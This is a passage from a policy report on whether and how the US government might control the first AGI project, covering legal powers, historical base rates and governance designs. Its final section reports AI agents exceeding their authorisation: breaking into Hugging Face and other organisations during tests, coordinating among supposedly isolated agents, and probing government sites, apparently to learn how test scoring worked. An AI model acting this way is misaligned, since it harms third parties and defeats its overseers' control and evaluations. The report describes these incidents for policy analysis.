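| Consortium of two or more laboratories | Contracts, with some protection from competition law | Rivals have to share their best methods |
| One private contractor | An ordinary or flexible contract | Congress has to find the money, and officials have to pick a winner |
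| Government laboratory | Money from Congress | The laboratories lack enough researchers and computers |
| Compelling a company to do the work | The Defense Production Act | Courts might not accept such a broad use of it |
| Nationalising a company during training | Probably a new law | Compensation, and staff who resign |

### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act is the most useful existing law for such a project. It lets the president make a company accept a government contract and fill it before other orders. Another provision gives competitors that cooperate under government supervision a defence against antitrust lawsuits, which would help a consortium. In 2023, President Biden used the Act in an executive order that made developers report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

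Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a more aggressive use of the Act, which also lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to defence. If the government took most of the advanced chips for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the president would have nationalised the field without buying any companies. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice.

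There are several reasons for doubt. The president would first have to find that the chips were scarce and essential, and that the government could not meet defence needs in a less disruptive way. Under the current rules, a company can normally refuse an order for something it does not supply, so the government could more easily demand chips or an existing model than an AGI that nobody has built. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

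The president's emergency economic powers are narrower. A 1977 law lets him declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could use it to stop an AI company from selling shares to a foreign state's investment fund, for example, or from renting its model to a Chinese laboratory. But he could not use it to make an American-owned company give the Pentagon its model's weights.

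The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation, usually the market value, when it takes private property for public use. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking investment at a value of about $1.4 trillion, more than 300 times DARPA's annual budget. Belfield expects that buying the leading companies would cost trillions, and that taking them without payment would meet fierce legal and political opposition. Temporary control could be cheaper. The government ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920 and paid the owners for their use. But unlike a railway, which still has its tracks if its managers leave, an AI company could lose much of its value if its researchers resigned.

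The main obstacle to seizure by presidential order is the steel case of 1952. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he lacked the authority. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in labour disputes and decided against it.

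In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on, Justice Robert Jackson explained that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. If Congress has been silent, the extent of his power is uncertain. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president who seized an AI company today would therefore have trouble arguing that Congress approved.

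According to the LessWrong essay, current laws appear adequate for the government to take control of AGI. They probably allow the government to put a great deal of pressure on the companies, but not to take over outright by presidential order. If Congress passed a law authorizing a takeover, the steel case would give the companies little protection, and their dispute would mostly be over compensation. A court ruling might also come too late. A judge could return a steel mill to its owners in working order, but if officials had already copied a model's weights, the ruling could not guarantee that every copy was deleted.

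### How often the government has controlled new technology

*Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* estimates the chance of state control by counting past cases, using a list of important technologies invented since the 1880s, such as the car, the laser and synthetic viruses. The US government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 cases, or 28 per cent, where control means making at least half of the important decisions about development and use. The counts include fractions because several parties shared some inventions. The electronic computer, for instance, counts as one-third government-controlled.

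The share was 35 per cent for technologies from the world wars and the Cold War, and 19 per cent for those from other periods. It was also higher for expensive technologies, at 3 out of 8, than for cheaper ones, at 4.7 out of 19.5. Since AGI will probably be expensive, the study counts each expensive case three times:

(3 × 3 + 4.7) ÷ (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 ÷ 43.5 ≈ 31 per cent.

The calculation is simple, but the data are weak. The list leaves out the gene-editing method CRISPR and mixes broad fields with single experiments. The comparison of war and peace is also mostly a comparison of the mid-twentieth century with other periods, so something else about those decades could explain the difference.

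The 2025 workshop used 35 American innovations, which its organisers sorted into five overlapping classes:

| Class of innovation | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Projects that cost more than 0.1 per cent of national income | 78% |
| Ambitious goals in science and engineering | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Earlier advances in AI | 23% |

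Giving the classes equal weight produces an estimate of 59 per cent, with a range from 21 to 88. The six professional forecasters and five policy experts who took part were more sceptical. They were asked to assume that by the end of 2035 an American developer would build an AI that speeds up research on AI methods tenfold. On average they gave a 34 per cent chance that a government-led project would build the first such AI, with the forecasters averaging 28 per cent and the experts 40. The most likely form was a consortium, at 14 per cent, followed by a single contractor at 9, nationalisation and a government laboratory at 4 each, and legal compulsion at 3.

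The participants were very unsure, and discussion hardly changed their minds. The choice of class matters much more than the arithmetic, since AGI arguably belongs in all five. The 78 per cent for very expensive projects probably deserves less weight. Governments led most of them partly because nobody else could afford to, which is not true of AI so far. Earlier advances in AI are the closest match, and the government led fewer than a quarter of those. The forecasters' 28 per cent therefore seems more plausible than the experts' 40.

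The strict definition also excludes the government acquiring an advanced model after a company has built it, which three participants thought was more likely. The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies already work this way.

### Other designs

Hastings-Woodhouse does not argue for or against a single government project, but asks how to make one less dangerous. Her main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to stop the work. It would vote at four points in the life of each model:

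1. before the main training run begins;
2. after that run, before the developers refine the model;
3. before anyone in the project uses the model for research or other work;
4. before it gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each point the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. The project could continue only if a large majority of the board agreed. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

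Auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules, possibly under a special inspector general like the one who examined spending on the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people who wanted to proceed would not be estimating it themselves.

The board would have much more power than its precedents. The scientists who advised on the atomic bomb in 1945 had no vote, and the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants can only make recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model, so she expects the board would have to order pauses. When it did, a president who had started the project to beat China would be under great pressure to replace the board's members or ask Congress to change the rules.

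Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He models it partly on the F-35 fighter program, in which partner countries paid different amounts and received different levels of access to technology and contracts. Allies could contribute money, talent and electricity, and they control essential parts of the chip supply. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips.

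He ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely American one. It comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and feasibility should count for more than any of the other six criteria. The F-35 itself ran far over budget and behind schedule. Still, partners who could withdraw their money or chips would be a check on an American president that a purely national project would lack.

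Chessen and Martell would copy the Apollo programme, which cost a share of national income similar to the Manhattan Project's but was civilian and public. They want the government to pay for energy, data, safety research and alternatives to today's models, and to help schools and small businesses use AI. This would spread the benefits more widely and might alarm China less. But Apollo was also a race against a rival, and its engineers had a much clearer goal than AGI.

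Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, offers another model. The government supported several companies at once and promised to buy doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. It agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine. It also used priority ratings under the Defense Production Act to get scarce supplies. The companies remained private and kept competing.

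An AGI programme on these lines could promise to buy any model that met demanding tests of security and reliability. This would avoid the cost of nationalisation and would not give one project a monopoly. But the vaccine programme relied on the Food and Drug Administration, an experienced regulator, to decide whether the vaccines worked, and AI has no equivalent. The leading AI companies also already have many customers, so advance purchases would probably do more good if they paid for extra security, such as data centres that can withstand foreign spies.

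### The AI agent intrusions of 2026

Aschenbrenner expects frightening demonstrations, such as AI that hacks critical systems on its own, to persuade the US government that it needs a project. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked.

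On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

The companies did more to slow down than the government did. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and stopped more in September. It then shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules. Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios.

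Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents. The White House also signed its voluntary accord with the companies and set up the Super Intelligence Force. But as of early December, the administration does not appear to have taken over an AI company, forced any of them to merge or asked Congress for the power to do either.

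This is evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, but it is not conclusive. He expected the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027 and the project to begin by 2028, so the forecast could still prove right. The intrusions also did limited damage and involved no foreign enemy. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but an attack on it does not cut off electricity. An AI that shut down a power grid, or proof that China had stolen a frontier model, would be a better test.

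The voluntary accord partly fits his account, because he expected companies to agree to government requests without a formal order. But he also expected those agreements to lead to a merger. The companies' own pauses may have made a merger less likely, since officials could tell themselves that the developers were dealing with the problem.

The administration came closest to compelling an AI company months before the Hugging Face attack, when Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. He wanted fewer restrictions on a model.
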